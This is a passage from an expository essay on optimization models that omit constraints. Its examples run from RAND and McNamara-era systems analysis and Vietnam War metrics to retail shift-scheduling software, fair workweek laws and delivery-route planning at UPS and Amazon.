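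McKean used "sub-optimization" to mean optimization by a lower level of an organization, such as a department, within its own area of responsibility. This adds a further difficulty, because the department feels its own costs more directly than those it imposes on others. A delivery department might choose the cheapest way to send out parts and thereby raise another department's transport bill. McKean compared this to a factory that burns soft coal and leaves "innocent bystanders" with higher laundry bills. The haulier's villagers are in the same position. McKean's remedy was for the department to use the criterion that top executives would choose if they examined the problem themselves. This helps only with costs inside the organization, unless the executives also care about the bystanders.

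### Whether narrower questions solved the problem

RAND narrowed the question partly because there were too many possible cases to analyze. Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, calculated that ten variables with four possible values each give more than a million cases. Analysts therefore have to "factor out" a smaller problem by keeping the variables that matter most and leaving out or combining the rest. They do this mainly by judgment, and Hitch thought that most failed systems analyses probably went wrong at this step, by including useless detail or excluding a critical factor. If he was right, simplifying a model to make it manageable is one of the main ways constraints go missing.

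According to Hitch, analysts could study some questions in isolation. For example, once the Air Force had decided to base some bombers in the United States, they could compare larger aircraft with refuelling in the air, because the choice had few important effects elsewhere. But the choice between American and overseas bases had political and strategic consequences that a study of bomber operations would miss.

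RAND's most famous narrower study was about bases. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) considered the distances from bases to targets, to supplies and to the points from which an enemy could attack, as well as how many bombers the Air Force would lose on the ground. They aimed first to examine which factors were critical, and then to apply the analysis to the bombing force of 1956–1961. Hounshell writes that this study had the greatest influence on Air Force policy of any RAND systems study before 1962. By Hitch's standard, however, such a study could not settle the choice of bases by itself, and analysts had to say frankly that they were covering only some of the important factors.

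A question can also be too narrow, and in one case Hitch describes, RAND found a better answer by widening it. The armament on some fighters gave them a 50% chance of destroying a bomber they intercepted, which seemed excellent to officers who remembered the Second World War. But getting a fighter into position was so expensive that extra armament barely affected the total cost, and the enemy might make only one massive atomic attack. Heavier armament would raise the chance of a kill by nearly half while reducing the fighter's performance by about 5%.

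A smaller study did not necessarily restore what R-173 had left out. *A sensitivity study of a strategic air attack situation* (Johnson and Thompson, 1953) again considered a single strike on the Soviet Union and did not cover a second. It varied the strength of the Soviet defences, which let readers see how much the best strategy depended on that assumption.

On this evidence, narrowing a study mostly made omissions easier to see. It solved the problem only where the effects outside the study were small, and analysts had to judge that before they began. After eight years at RAND, Hitch claimed only "moderate success" with criteria, mostly in finding rules about which ones to avoid. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), he argued that analysts often cannot contribute to low-level decisions unless they also work on the higher-level objectives.

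Hitch's more practical advice in 1955 was to stop relying on a single best guess about the future. If a plan depends on ten guesses, each 60% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6%. He suggested looking for a force that would do well in several futures, such as bombers that normally used overseas bases but could refuel in the air and fly from the United States if they lost those bases. If no such force existed, the analyst could calculate the cost of insurance, such as adding some very long-range aircraft, and let commanders decide whether to pay it. *Defense Decisions*, a conference paper from 1961, when systems analysis was gaining ground in the Pentagon, likewise credits operations research's greatest defence successes mainly to the design of better systems and gives large models a secondary role.

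## Pentagon systems analysis and the Vietnam War

RAND's methods moved into the Pentagon in 1961, when Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, made Charles Hitch his comptroller. Hitch put Alain Enthoven, an economist who had worked for him at RAND, in charge of systems analysis. In 1965 Enthoven's group became a separate Office of Systems Analysis under an assistant secretary. The group changed how the United States chose its weapons, but after the Vietnam War many people remembered McNamara's Pentagon mainly for trusting numbers too much.

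### Missions, costs and the flat of the curve

In *Oral History Transcript*, an interview recorded shortly before he left office, Enthoven (1968) describes the budget system that he and Hitch set out to change. The old defence budget listed spending by type, such as personnel, procurement and research. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended forces to the Secretary without saying what they would cost, and the budget staff recommended totals without saying what forces the money would buy. Program budgeting grouped all costs by mission, such as strategic retaliation or tactical air power, so the Secretary could compare alternative forces and their costs. In 1968 the Chiefs agreed on forces that would have cost $110 billion, although the department had asked Congress for about $80 billion the year before.

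To compare alternatives, the analysts chose a measure of effectiveness, listed the ways of achieving it and estimated the cost of each. They looked for the greatest effect within a given budget, or the cheapest way to achieve a given effect. One early case was the B-70, a bomber designed to fly higher, faster and farther than its predecessors. In *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, a mid-1980s American Heritage interview, Enthoven recalls that his side asked which weapons could survive a Soviet attack and strike back. Missiles could destroy bombers on their few airfields, but a surprise attack could not knock out submarines carrying Polaris missiles. The government cancelled the B-70 and built the submarines faster. Survival was now the main criterion, although RAND's 1950 bomber study had given it little weight.

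The office also used marginal analysis, estimating what the next dollar would buy. A curve of targets destroyed against money spent rises steeply at first and then levels off, because the early missiles have already hit the targets worth hitting. Enthoven called this the "flat-of-the-curve" argument. Analysts could use it to oppose buying more of a weapon while granting that the weapon was useful.

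Not every decision followed these principles. In 1971 Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published *How Much Is Enough?*, a book about their work. According to Barrett's review in Time magazine, *Too Little McNamara?*, they explained that the F-111 aircraft was disappointing because McNamara had let the Air Force and the Navy impose more performance requirements than one aircraft could meet. In linear programming terms, the problem was infeasible because it had too many constraints to satisfy at once.

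### A judgment that became a number

The best-known use of marginal analysis concerned nuclear weapons. McNamara's officials wanted enough of them to deter a Soviet attack, and they called the standard "assured destruction". As the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Enthoven and Smith's book explains, American forces had to be able to destroy 20–25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry, even after a Soviet attack. With the lower population figure, the problem was roughly

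minimize C(w) subject to P(w) ≥ 20%, I(w) ≥ 50%.

Here w is the number of one-megaton warheads that reach the Soviet Union, C is the cost of the force needed to deliver them, P is the share of the population killed and I is the share of industry destroyed. The office calculated that 100 warheads would kill 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industry. With 200 warheads, the percentages would rise to 21% and 72%. Beyond 200, the additional destruction was small compared with the expense.

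The population requirement is the binding one, because a hundred warheads already satisfy the industrial requirement, while killing a fifth of the population takes nearly twice as many. If McNamara had set the figure at 15%, about half as many warheads would have been enough, and at 25%, 200 would have been too few. Enthoven and Smith called the threshold a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and said that the President and Congress had accepted it. They did not claim to have calculated it.

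Although the curve shows where more warheads stop adding much destruction, it cannot show that Soviet leaders would be deterred by the prospect of losing a fifth of their people but not a seventh. To choose the number, someone had to judge how much loss an opponent would accept. McNamara stated the number publicly, so others could at least dispute it.

### An opponent who reacts

Some judgments entered the calculations without anyone identifying them as assumptions. When the Army proposed a defence of American cities against Soviet missiles, it estimated the system's effectiveness from the officially approved intelligence forecasts of Soviet forces. Enthoven points out that the forecasters had assumed the United States would have no such defence. If the United States built one, the Soviet Union would have a strong reason to add multiple warheads and decoys, at fairly low cost.

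McNamara asked Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to go through the competing calculations together and write down where they disagreed. They found dozens of disputes, most of which made little difference to the results. One concerned a plan to give up some cities at the last minute and concentrate the defence on others. The Soviet reaction, which had received little attention, made a decisive difference. They gave McNamara tables of the system's effectiveness with and without a Soviet reaction, so that he could judge which was more likely. Enthoven credits McNamara with spotting the problem.

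In this case, human inspection found something the modellers had left out. This required a powerful official who doubted the answer and a staff outside the Army. It also required separate calculations to compare, because nothing in the Army's documents alone indicated that the Soviet Union might respond.

### Body counts and hamlets

In Vietnam the question was whether the United States was winning. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) contrasts the war with the Normandy campaign of 1944, when commanders could follow their progress on a map. American ground forces arriving in Vietnam in 1965 found no clear front lines, and occupying land no longer showed that they had defeated anyone there.

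At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander, his goals for the year. He was to increase the share of the population living in secure areas, deny bases to the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in the South, and inflict losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Westmoreland thought the last goal had to come first. Planners called the point at which enemy losses would overtake replacements the "crossover point". The body count, the number of enemy dead that American units reported, was one of the main measures of progress toward it.

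Daddis set out to correct the common belief that the Army simply counted bodies. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, which draws largely on Daddis's later work, says the American command collected more than 180 metrics. The Hamlet Evaluation System assessed pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the Saigon government's control, hamlet by hamlet. Other systems covered the training of South Vietnamese troops, enemy activity and popular opinion. Computers in Saigon processed the results day and night, but Askonas argues that nobody could make sense of them without a strategy that ranked some measures above others.

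Askonas also defends the body count's accuracy at headquarters. More of the reported deaths came from artillery and bombing than from infantry patrols, and officers assessed those strikes more cautiously. He thinks the totals were probably wrong by no more than 15–20%. Even if he is right, Westmoreland could not have learned from the body count how many more men the North was willing to lose.

The body count did more damage in the field. Officers usually commanded a unit for six or twelve months, which was long enough to produce a high body count but not to build support for a government. Their superiors judged them partly by the numbers they reported, so they had reasons to go on unnecessary missions and to count some of the dead twice. Robert Gard, a retired general quoted by Askonas, said that officers judged this way tended to count every body as an enemy soldier. In Operation Speedy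 Express, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. That ratio is a reason to doubt the total, though it doesn't prove that most of the dead were civilians, because survivors may have carried weapons away. Officials in charge of pacification were furious because the operation had undone years of their work, but the division's commander was promoted.

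### The McNamara fallacy

The pollster Daniel Yankelovich described the general error in 1972, in a publication about new demands on business. Stavrow quotes his four steps in *The McNamara Fallacy*. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. They then disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume that what they can't easily measure isn't important, and finally they say it doesn't exist. Yankelovich called the last step "suicide". The error is now known as the McNamara fallacy, and MetaFilter's *The McNamara Fallacy* (2018) collects examples of people applying the name to medicine, education, advertising and other fields.

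Critics say the neglected considerations in Vietnam were political. According to Daddis, commanders searching for enemy units overlooked how much of the Vietcong's power came from political organization in the villages. The Saigon government went through a series of coups between 1963 and 1965, and killing insurgents did not make it more legitimate to the rural population. Askonas adds that American planners neglected the enemy's will and vastly underestimated the losses the North was prepared to take.

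The full charge is hard to reconcile with the 180 metrics. The command built a computer system to measure security in the hamlets, so it did not presume that security was unimportant. It did not treat public opinion as nonexistent either. Yankelovich's second step fits better, because a hamlet's score could stand in for political loyalty without measuring it well. Westmoreland's priorities probably mattered more than any gap in the data, because he put off his political goals until the enemy's main units were beaten.

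The analysts were aware of the danger. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, a RAND guide for officials edited by Quade and Boucher (1968), listed "neglect of the subjective elements" and letting a model take the decision-maker's place among common fallacies. Quade and Boucher still maintained that systems analysis gave better results than any alternative. After the war, the GAO (1980), Congress's auditor, again emphasized the limits of quantitative methods in defence decisions and the need for human judgment.

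### The case for the Office of Systems Analysis

Enthoven and Smith answer that their office advised on future forces and budgets and had little part in the main decisions about Vietnam. Barrett reports their complaint that "no one" insisted on systematic efforts to understand the war. When Enthoven offered informal studies, the Joint Chiefs dismissed them. Enthoven had made a similar case in December 1968, while he was still in office and before their book appeared. He said that his methods were hardly used in military operations and that the department's unsatisfactory experiences had usually come from too little analysis.

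Enthoven also rejected the idea that analysis should replace judgment. In his view, "there is no such thing as a best answer" to problems of defence, so his office tried to identify the bad answers and avoid disaster and gross waste. If analysts did not know a factor's value, they ran the calculation with a low, a high and a most probable value. If all three led to the same choice, the factor hardly mattered; otherwise, the Secretary might want to buy insurance. He agreed that nobody can put an intangible into a calculation, but he thought that good numerical work gave the Secretary more time to think about intangibles.

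The most persuasive part of this defence is the office's work on the war. From January 1967 it published a regular *Southeast Asia Analysis Report* and sent about 350 copies of each issue to readers including the White House, the CIA and the command in Saigon. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints every article, including the rebuttals the office invited.

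In May 1967 the analysts examined whether American forces could wear down an enemy who might refuse to fight. They classified 56 firefights from 1966 using detailed accounts of the combat. In 47 of them (84%), the enemy had knowingly stood and fought, and in 37 the enemy had attacked or ambushed the Americans. The analysts also read reports on 77 operations. These explained only 38% of the enemy casualties, but where it was clear who had sought the contact, 62% had occurred in fights that the enemy sought. The firefights were not a random sample, but a separate Army study of different battles found that the enemy had started 88% of them.

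An example with invented numbers shows why this made the strategy fail. Suppose the enemy can replace 8,000 men a month. American operations kill 3,000 a month, and the enemy loses another 100 in each attack it launches. If it launches 70 attacks in a month, it loses 10,000 men, and an American planner will conclude that its army is shrinking by 2,000 a month. But the enemy can cut its attacks to 40, lose 7,000 men and grow by 1,000. If the Americans then double the number killed in their own operations to 6,000, the enemy can still hold its losses to 8,000 by launching only 20 attacks. The planner's mistake is to treat the number of attacks as fixed when the enemy chooses it, the same mistake the Army had made about Soviet missiles.

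A second study, in 1968, compared casualties with the pace of operations on each side. The analysts found little or no relationship between the level of allied operations and the number of enemy or American deaths, while the rate of enemy attacks accounted for about 85% of the variation in both sides' deaths. They called the statistics alone tentative, because a correlation does not establish who controls the losses, but added that the enemy had enough manpower to continue for at least three more years at the loss rates of early 1968. They considered a strategy of attrition "untenable" as long as the enemy controlled their own losses. Barrett mentions another study from the office, on the bombing of North Vietnam, which found that Hanoi was replacing its losses with less strain than Washington had expected.

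So the office used numbers to show flaws in a strategy that others had justified with numbers. This is strong evidence against the claim that counting itself misled the United States. It is a weaker defense of McNamara, because he had helped set the attrition goal at Honolulu, and the strategy was already under way when the first issue of the report appeared almost a year later. Barrett thought that Enthoven and Smith never satisfactorily explained why McNamara failed to apply his own techniques to his largest undertaking.

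### Where a missing constraint fits the story

Daddis traces the strategy of attrition to commanders' experience in the Second World War and Korea, where destroying the enemy's forces had been the way to win. Because the strategy did not come from solving an optimization model, the idea of a missing constraint applies to Vietnam only by analogy.

The analogy with operations research is closest for officers in the field. An officer who needed a high body count within six months had something like an objective function, and the safety of villagers did not constrain him firmly enough. The villagers were in the position of the people on the haulier's village road, but worse off. The haulier's model ignored the noise of the lorries, whereas an officer who counted a dead villager as an enemy soldier recorded the harm as progress. A limit on civilian deaths would have helped only if someone other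 than the officer counted the dead.

The body count was therefore mainly a misleading measure. Even an accurate count was misleading because the enemy could replace the dead, and the counts became less accurate once careers depended on them. Stockfisch's *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management* (1976) describes a similar problem in Pentagon budgeting. The military services knew that McNamara's successors would use the services' studies to divide the budget, so they had reason to produce numbers that favoured their own programs. Stockfisch, a former RAND researcher, complained that few of the combat models had been tested against real data, and that quantitative analysis had become "a tool of advocacy". He wanted to give the services larger budgets to allocate themselves. This might have improved the information, but it would also have weakened the independent review that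 exposed the Army's assumption about Soviet missiles.

The enemy's control over their own losses could be written as a constraint that monthly losses cannot exceed what the enemy will accept. If they accept no more than they can replace, the crossover point, where losses exceed replacements, is infeasible. But this constraint is a limit on what was possible, and planners could find it without any ethical or political objection. Their model of the enemy was wrong, and they could learn that from better data, as they did in 1967.

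Political legitimacy was one of the war's aims, so leaving it out would have been a fault in the objective. The list of goals from Honolulu included security for the population, but the command had no way to decide how much attrition was worth giving up for it, and the 180 metrics could not provide one. Hitch had called this the problem of choosing a criterion.

The neglect of the office's studies is a different kind of failure, because the analysts had found the error and told the people in charge. Enthoven said in the 1980s that Westmoreland did not think he needed a hard-nosed analysis of which operations worked. Enthoven compared him to surgeons who avoid careful evaluations of surgery for fear of learning that their work is ineffective.

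## Shift scheduling software and workers' lives

Many American shops and restaurants use optimization models to set their weekly schedules. The software forecasts customer demand for each part of the day, then finds the shifts that cover it at the lowest labour cost. In its basic form, the model has no constraint that guarantees workers enough rest between shifts or gives parents enough notice to arrange childcare. Since 2014, several American cities and the state of Oregon have imposed such constraints by law.

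### From a sales forecast to a shift

Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe how a retail chain builds a schedule. To forecast a week, the finance department starts with the store's sales or customer traffic in the same week of the previous year and adjusts for business trends and the weather. In Marketplace's *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm*, Lambert says a forecast for Chicago might also allow for a Bears game. The company then converts expected sales into hours of labour. The software gives these hours to full-time workers first and spreads the rest among part-timers, who have usually offered more hours than the store needs.

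In outline, the model for choosing shifts is

minimize h·x subject to Ax ≥ d, x ≥ 0.

Here x is the number of people on each possible shift, and h is the length of each shift in paid hours. Each row of A stands for one interval of the day, with a 1 for each shift that covers it and a 0 for the others, and d is the number of workers the store needs in each interval. The intervals can be short, since a chain such as Gap records its sales and traffic every 15 minutes. The entries of x must also be whole numbers.

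Suppose a shop needs two workers from 9 to 12, five from 12 to 14 and two from 14 to 17. That makes 6 + 10 + 6 = 22 hours of work, so no schedule can cover the day with fewer than 22 paid hours. Several schedules reach this minimum, and they affect the workers differently.

| Shifts | Two-hour shifts | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two 9–17, three 12–14 | 3 | 22 |
| Two 9–14, two 12–17, one 12–14 | 1 | 22 |
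| Two 9–14, two 12–17, one 11–15 | 0 | 24 |
| Two 9–17, three 11–15 | 0 | 28 |

In the top row, three people travel to work for two hours' pay, and in the next row only one does. Both schedules use 22 paid hours, so the solver could return either. If the shop allowed at most one two-hour shift a day, it would pay nothing extra, and the shadow price of that limit would be zero. A minimum shift of four hours would raise the lowest possible total to 24 paid hours, an increase of 9%. It would also break the tie, because lengthening all three short shifts in the top row would bring that schedule to 28.

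The software also treats equal-cost options as interchangeable when it assigns people to shifts. Suppose two baristas earn the same wage and are both available on Saturday morning, but one closed the store late on Friday. Assigning either to open on Saturday costs the same, so a model without a rule about rest does not favour the better-rested barista.

### Jannette Navarro's schedule

The New York Times article *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (August 2014) described Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old Starbucks barista in San Diego and the single mother of a four-year-old boy. She earned $9 an hour and rarely learned her schedule more than three days before the start of the working week. Over the Fourth of July weekend, she was due to work until 11 p.m. on Friday, then from 4 a.m. on Saturday and from 5 a.m. on Sunday. She had five hours between the first two shifts, including the journey home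 and back. Retail workers call a closing shift followed by an opening shift a "clopening".

Her hours also kept her from committing to the classes she needed to finish a degree. She relied on an aunt to look after her son, and the aunt resented the erratic schedule. She was afraid that if she asked for steadier hours, she would get fewer of them. Scheduling software often has a constraint for availability, but workers may not state their limits if they think they will lose pay by doing so.

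Starbucks used software from Kronos, whose vice president for business development told The New York Times that it was "like magic". Within two days of the article, Starbucks promised to post schedules a week ahead and to make the software more flexible. *The Grind* (Sen and Gleason, 2015), a report for the Center for Popular Democracy, which campaigns for workers, says that the company was largely restating its existing policies. One of these policies required eight hours between a closing and an opening shift, which Navarro's five-hour break had violated. When employees pressed for more, Starbucks told managers to give ten days' notice of schedules.

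In March 2015 the campaigning platform Coworker.org surveyed Starbucks employees and received over 200 responses from stores in 37 US states. Sen and Gleason report that 48% of these workers still got their schedules a week or less in advance. Nearly a quarter said that they or their colleagues still worked clopenings, and 60% of those who worked them had seven hours or less between shifts. Coworker.org recruited the respondents from people who had signed a petition to the company, so the percentages probably overstate the problem across Starbucks. They are still good evidence that not every store was following the company's instructions.

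### Sleep, stress and children

Unstable hours like Navarro's are common in retail. Williams and colleagues cite a national survey of retail employees aged 26 to 32 in which 87% said their weekly hours fluctuated, by an average of 48% of their usual hours. The largest source of data on the consequences is the Shift Project, which the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett founded to survey hourly workers in retail and food service. By the time of Schneider's interview with Harvard Kennedy School (2022), 84,000 workers had reported on their schedules, finances and health.

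Schneider says that workers with unstable schedules sleep worse, are less happy and have much higher psychological distress. About a third of workers in these jobs are parents. Their children have less regular bedtimes and childcare, and more behavioural problems, when the parents' schedules are unstable. Survey data make it hard to separate the effect of the schedule from that of low pay or a bad employer, since these often go together. But Schneider calls the finding on sleep very robust, because other researchers have reached it in different settings with different methods.

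The data are weaker on whether software made matters worse, because the project began collecting them in 2016, when scheduling software was already widespread. Other sources suggest that hours became more volatile around the recession of 2007–2009 and stayed that way for less educated, lower-paid workers. Schneider points out that a manager can produce this volatility without an algorithm.

### Whether unstable schedules saved money

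Variable shifts can harm workers and still benefit employers. If they save a lot of money, a constraint on them is expensive, and employers have a reason to resist it. Williams, Lambert and their colleague Saravanan Kesavan tested whether employers gain from variable shifts in an experiment at Gap from November 2015 to August 2016.

Twenty-eight Gap stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas took part in the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 16 to more stable scheduling and 9 to a control group. The other three, which had already tried out the changes, joined the treatment group without randomization. Gap had by then told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they began. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of changes beyond these.

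Managers in the 19 treatment stores tried to standardize shift start and end times and give people the same shifts each week. They also offered a core group of part-timers a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours, and employees could swap shifts through an app. In 13 of the stores, Gap paid for more workers at times when the researchers expected extra staff would increase sales.

In their initial report, Williams and colleagues estimated that the changes raised median sales by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. Their later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, used an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares stores by the group they were assigned to, whether or not their managers carried out the changes. According to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*, the article estimated a 3.3% rise in sales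 and a 1.8% saving in labour, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. The labour saving came from greater effort and less lateness.

These gains are striking because the schedules changed so little. Even in the best quarter, the start or end of 38% of shifts in the treatment stores moved by at least 15 minutes after managers posted the schedule, compared with 43% in the control stores. The average employee did not get more hours, and about half of the part-timers still wanted more. The extra staff also make the result harder to interpret, since they could have raised sales even if schedules had not become more stable. They cost only about $31,200, against an estimated $2.9 million in extra revenue, but revenue isn't profit, and the researchers had no good estimate of the time managers spent on the changes.

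A second finding helps explain why schedules were unstable. Changes in customer traffic accounted for only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed head office for much of the rest, which changed promotions and deliveries at short notice and sent executives on visits. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another used 70 hours of labour to prepare for a visit that never took place.

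"Call to Duty", a 2021 study of restaurants by Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou, provides more detailed evidence on last-minute changes. One of the researchers summarizes it in Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*. They analysed about 1.4 million transactions from January to September 2016 at 25 restaurants of a casual dining chain. The chain posted schedules a week ahead, but managers sometimes added a shift at short notice, usually two days before, or asked servers on the day to stay longer. The researchers compared the size of customers' bills under each arrangement, controlling for the server, party size and time. Because managers tend to add staff when sales are high, the researchers also used instrumental variables, a statistical method, to separate the schedule's effect from that of unobserved demand.

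When servers stayed on with no notice, the average bill fell by 4.4%, or $2.20 on a bill of $50. The servers recommended extra or more expensive items less often. Shifts added a couple of days ahead had no significant effect on average, but they raised the bills of the best salespeople by 4.3%. The researchers think the chance to earn more made up for the inconvenience, because these shifts lasted six hours on average, while the same-day extensions lasted only two and a half. They then built a scheduling model that included the lost sales and found that relying less on same-day changes could raise expected profit by up to 1%, a useful gain in an industry with net margins of 3–5%.

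Both studies suggest that some of the instability in schedules cost employers money. The software counted the wages that a flexible schedule saved but not the sales it lost, so part of the problem was the objective. However, correcting the objective would protect workers only to the extent that stable schedules are profitable. A restaurant that accounted for lost sales would still add shifts at two days' notice, however hard it was for a parent to find childcare. Limits that workers would insist on even when those limits reduce profit have to be included as constraints.

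It is also unclear how far employers believed the results. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reports that Gap had not committed to stable scheduling when the initial report came out, and had already cut its notice period from two weeks to ten days. Williams and colleagues argue that employers are reluctant because payroll savings are immediate and visible, while lost customers are hard to measure. Gap may also have hesitated because a chain-wide change might have required new software, a cost the trial did not include.

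### Fair workweek laws

Lawmakers have added some of the missing constraints. Fair workweek laws, also known as predictive scheduling laws, apply in Oregon and in cities including San Francisco, Seattle, New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and Los Angeles. Mondaq's *Untangling The Varying Requirements Of State And Local Fair Workweek Laws*, a guide for employers, lists the usual terms. Employers must post schedules at least 14 days ahead, get workers' consent before adding hours, and pay a premium for later changes. They must also get consent and pay extra for shifts less than 10 or 11 hours apart, and offer new shifts to existing staff before hiring.

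In the model, a premium is a penalty, like the charge on village trips in the haulier's problem. New York's fast-food rules require a $100 premium and the worker's written consent for a clopening. If the law required only the premium, an employer would still schedule a clopening whenever avoiding it cost more than $100. The consent rule lets the worker refuse whatever the premium, but a worker in Navarro's position might agree for fear of losing hours. The law addresses that fear by forbidding fast-food employers to cut anyone's hours by more than 15% without just cause.

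Employers object that the laws remove the flexibility they need and could lead to closures and job losses. In the shop example, giving notice could raise the wage bill. Suppose the shop needs five workers at lunchtime on half of all days and three on the others. If it could decide each morning, it would pay for 22 hours on busy days and 18 on quiet ones, an average of 20. If it had to fix the schedule two weeks ahead and always wanted enough staff, it would pay for 22 hours every day, 10% more.

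This cost applies only to changes that the employer cannot foresee. Gap's head office could have announced many of its promotions and visits earlier, so a notice rule might have forced it to plan better without adding many paid hours. The objection is stronger where demand is unpredictable, and some legislatures have accepted it. Arkansas, Georgia, Iowa and Tennessee prohibit their cities from passing such laws.

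Based on the restaurant study, Brookings suggests shortening the notice period from two weeks to a few days, like the 72 hours New York requires for retail workers. But the study measured servers' sales, which are little evidence of whether they could find childcare. Navarro often had about three days' notice, so a 72-hour rule would hardly have helped her.

Starbucks agreed to a $38.9 million settlement on 1 December 2025, eleven years after its promises to Navarro's colleagues. It was the largest worker protection settlement in New York City's history, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025). More than $35.5 million was for over 15,000 workers, most of whom would receive $50 for each week they had worked between July 2021 and July 2024. The city said it had found more than half a million violations at over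 300 stores, and that most of the company's employees in New York had never received regular schedules.

These are the city's own findings, and no court tested them. Violation counts can also depend on paperwork, because many of the laws presume that an employer without proper records has broken the rules. But here the investigators also had reports from hundreds of employees and data from Starbucks.

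The city has continued to bring cases against other companies. Reuters' *Taco Bell, Dunkin franchisee to pay $1.5 million in NYC scheduling case* reported in March 2026 that New York had opened 57 investigations of fast-food employers in 2025. World Journal's *違反勞工法4企業 賠償、罰款共230萬元* reported that Walgreens agreed in July 2026 to pay over $1.6 million to more than 570 workers at three Brooklyn stores. The city accused Walgreens of giving less than 72 hours' notice and adding hours without proper notice or consent.

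Under more specific regulations that took effect on 1 June 2026, Chicago employers must tell new workers which days, times and places to expect, and whether to expect on-call shifts. According to National Law Review's *Chicago Recalibrates Fair Workweek Rules, Which Took Effect June 1* (2026), the city's law covers only workers in certain industries, at larger employers, who earn no more than $32.60 an hour or about $62,560 a year.

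### Software settings and the people who choose them

A software vendor could argue that its product does what customers ask and that managers' settings cause the harm. The Starbucks survey partly supports this. In it, 48% of respondents got a week's notice or less, while 18% got three weeks. Sen and Gleason conclude that the difference seemed to depend on the store manager. Since all the managers worked for the same company, the software alone can't explain the variation.

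When Gap decided to end on-call shifts, it changed its scheduling software so that managers could not enter them, and the practice stopped at once. The same software could therefore produce schedules with or without on-call shifts, depending on what head office wanted. The two-week notice rule, by contrast, relied on managers' cooperation, and three stores with high management turnover mostly failed to follow it.

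But the software's design made it harder for managers to offer regular shifts. Gap's system treated workers as interchangeable, regardless of skill, and managers could not simply copy one week's schedule into the next. To keep people's shifts regular, they usually had to override some or all of the computed schedule, which took time. Williams and colleagues trace most such algorithms to methods for scheduling factory machines, for which advance notice of hours doesn't matter. A vendor that makes regular shifts difficult to enter is partly responsible when managers don't offer them.

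Blaming "managers" also overlooks the difference in power between store managers and head office. Gap's head office gave store managers a fixed budget of hours. If they exceeded it, an email to the whole district highlighted their store in red. The New York Times reported that chains often based managers' pay on how efficiently they staffed their stores. A store manager could replace an exhausted barista on one Saturday morning, but only head office could change the budget or tell the vendor to add a rule about rest.

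## Delivery routes and what drivers know

Delivery companies also use optimization models to plan people's working days. But drivers can depart from the plan once they leave the depot, and the company usually has a record of the route they took. UPS and Amazon have both used such records to look for constraints missing from their models.

### The vehicle routing problem

The vehicle routing problem is to divide a set of deliveries among vans and choose the order of each van's stops, usually to minimize total distance or time. Research on it began with a 1959 paper by Dantzig and J. H. Ramser on dispatching trucks. Once the packages are in the vans, each driver has a travelling salesman problem, which is to find the quickest round that visits every stop and returns to the depot. In outline, the model is

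minimize Σ tᵢⱼxᵢⱼ subject to one arrival at and one departure from every stop, in a single loop.

Here tᵢⱼ is the travel time from stop i to stop j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the driver goes directly from i to j and 0 otherwise.

Computers can now solve this problem almost perfectly for a single van. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, tested their program on 1,107 real Amazon rounds. With one second of computing per round, a laptop came within half a second of the shortest possible travel time on average. The drivers' routes were 12.9% longer, with about 204 minutes of travel instead of 181. Amazon had rated all the drivers' routes as high quality, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the extra 23 minutes.

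Drivers know things that a table of travel times leaves out. An Amazon announcement quoted by Cook and colleagues lists some of them: which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where to park and which stops are convenient to serve together. UPS drivers also know when a school lets out, and that businesses expect deliveries early in the day and collections at the end. If the order of stops doesn't match the order in which the packages were loaded, the driver has to search the van for them.

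### How UPS developed ORION

UPS discovered many of these constraints while developing ORION, software that tells drivers the order in which to make their stops. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes the project from inside the company. Since the 1970s, UPS engineers had given each area a "base route" that put all its streets in a fixed order. Drivers roughly followed it, but used their judgment when a street had no deliveries or a package was urgent.

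The first version of ORION ignored the base route and looked for the cheapest order of stops that met customers' time windows. A team followed the computed routes by car for several months and concluded that drivers could not use them. UPS stopped the tests and gave the project team 12 months to show that ORION could work.

The routes changed from day to day and took no account of how the van was loaded. They also put some deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when the driver was due to go there anyway to collect packages. Some of the trouble came from bad map data, which put customers in the wrong places and gave inaccurate travel times.

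The team could not simply add the missing rules, because UPS had few written rules about what made a route good, even after about a century of deliveries. Its members spent months building routes by hand for a single round in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and eventually decided to include the base route in the model. From past deliveries, they worked out the earliest and latest position that each customer usually had in the round. They then added a penalty of pe + ql to the cost for each customer, with

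D + e ≥ L, D − l ≤ U.

Here D is the customer's position in the new route, and L and U are the earliest and latest usual positions. The variables e and l measure how many places too early or too late the customer is, and p and q are the penalties per place. Suppose a customer is usually served between third and tenth, and q is $1. The solver will place that customer fourteenth only if doing so saves more than $4 elsewhere.

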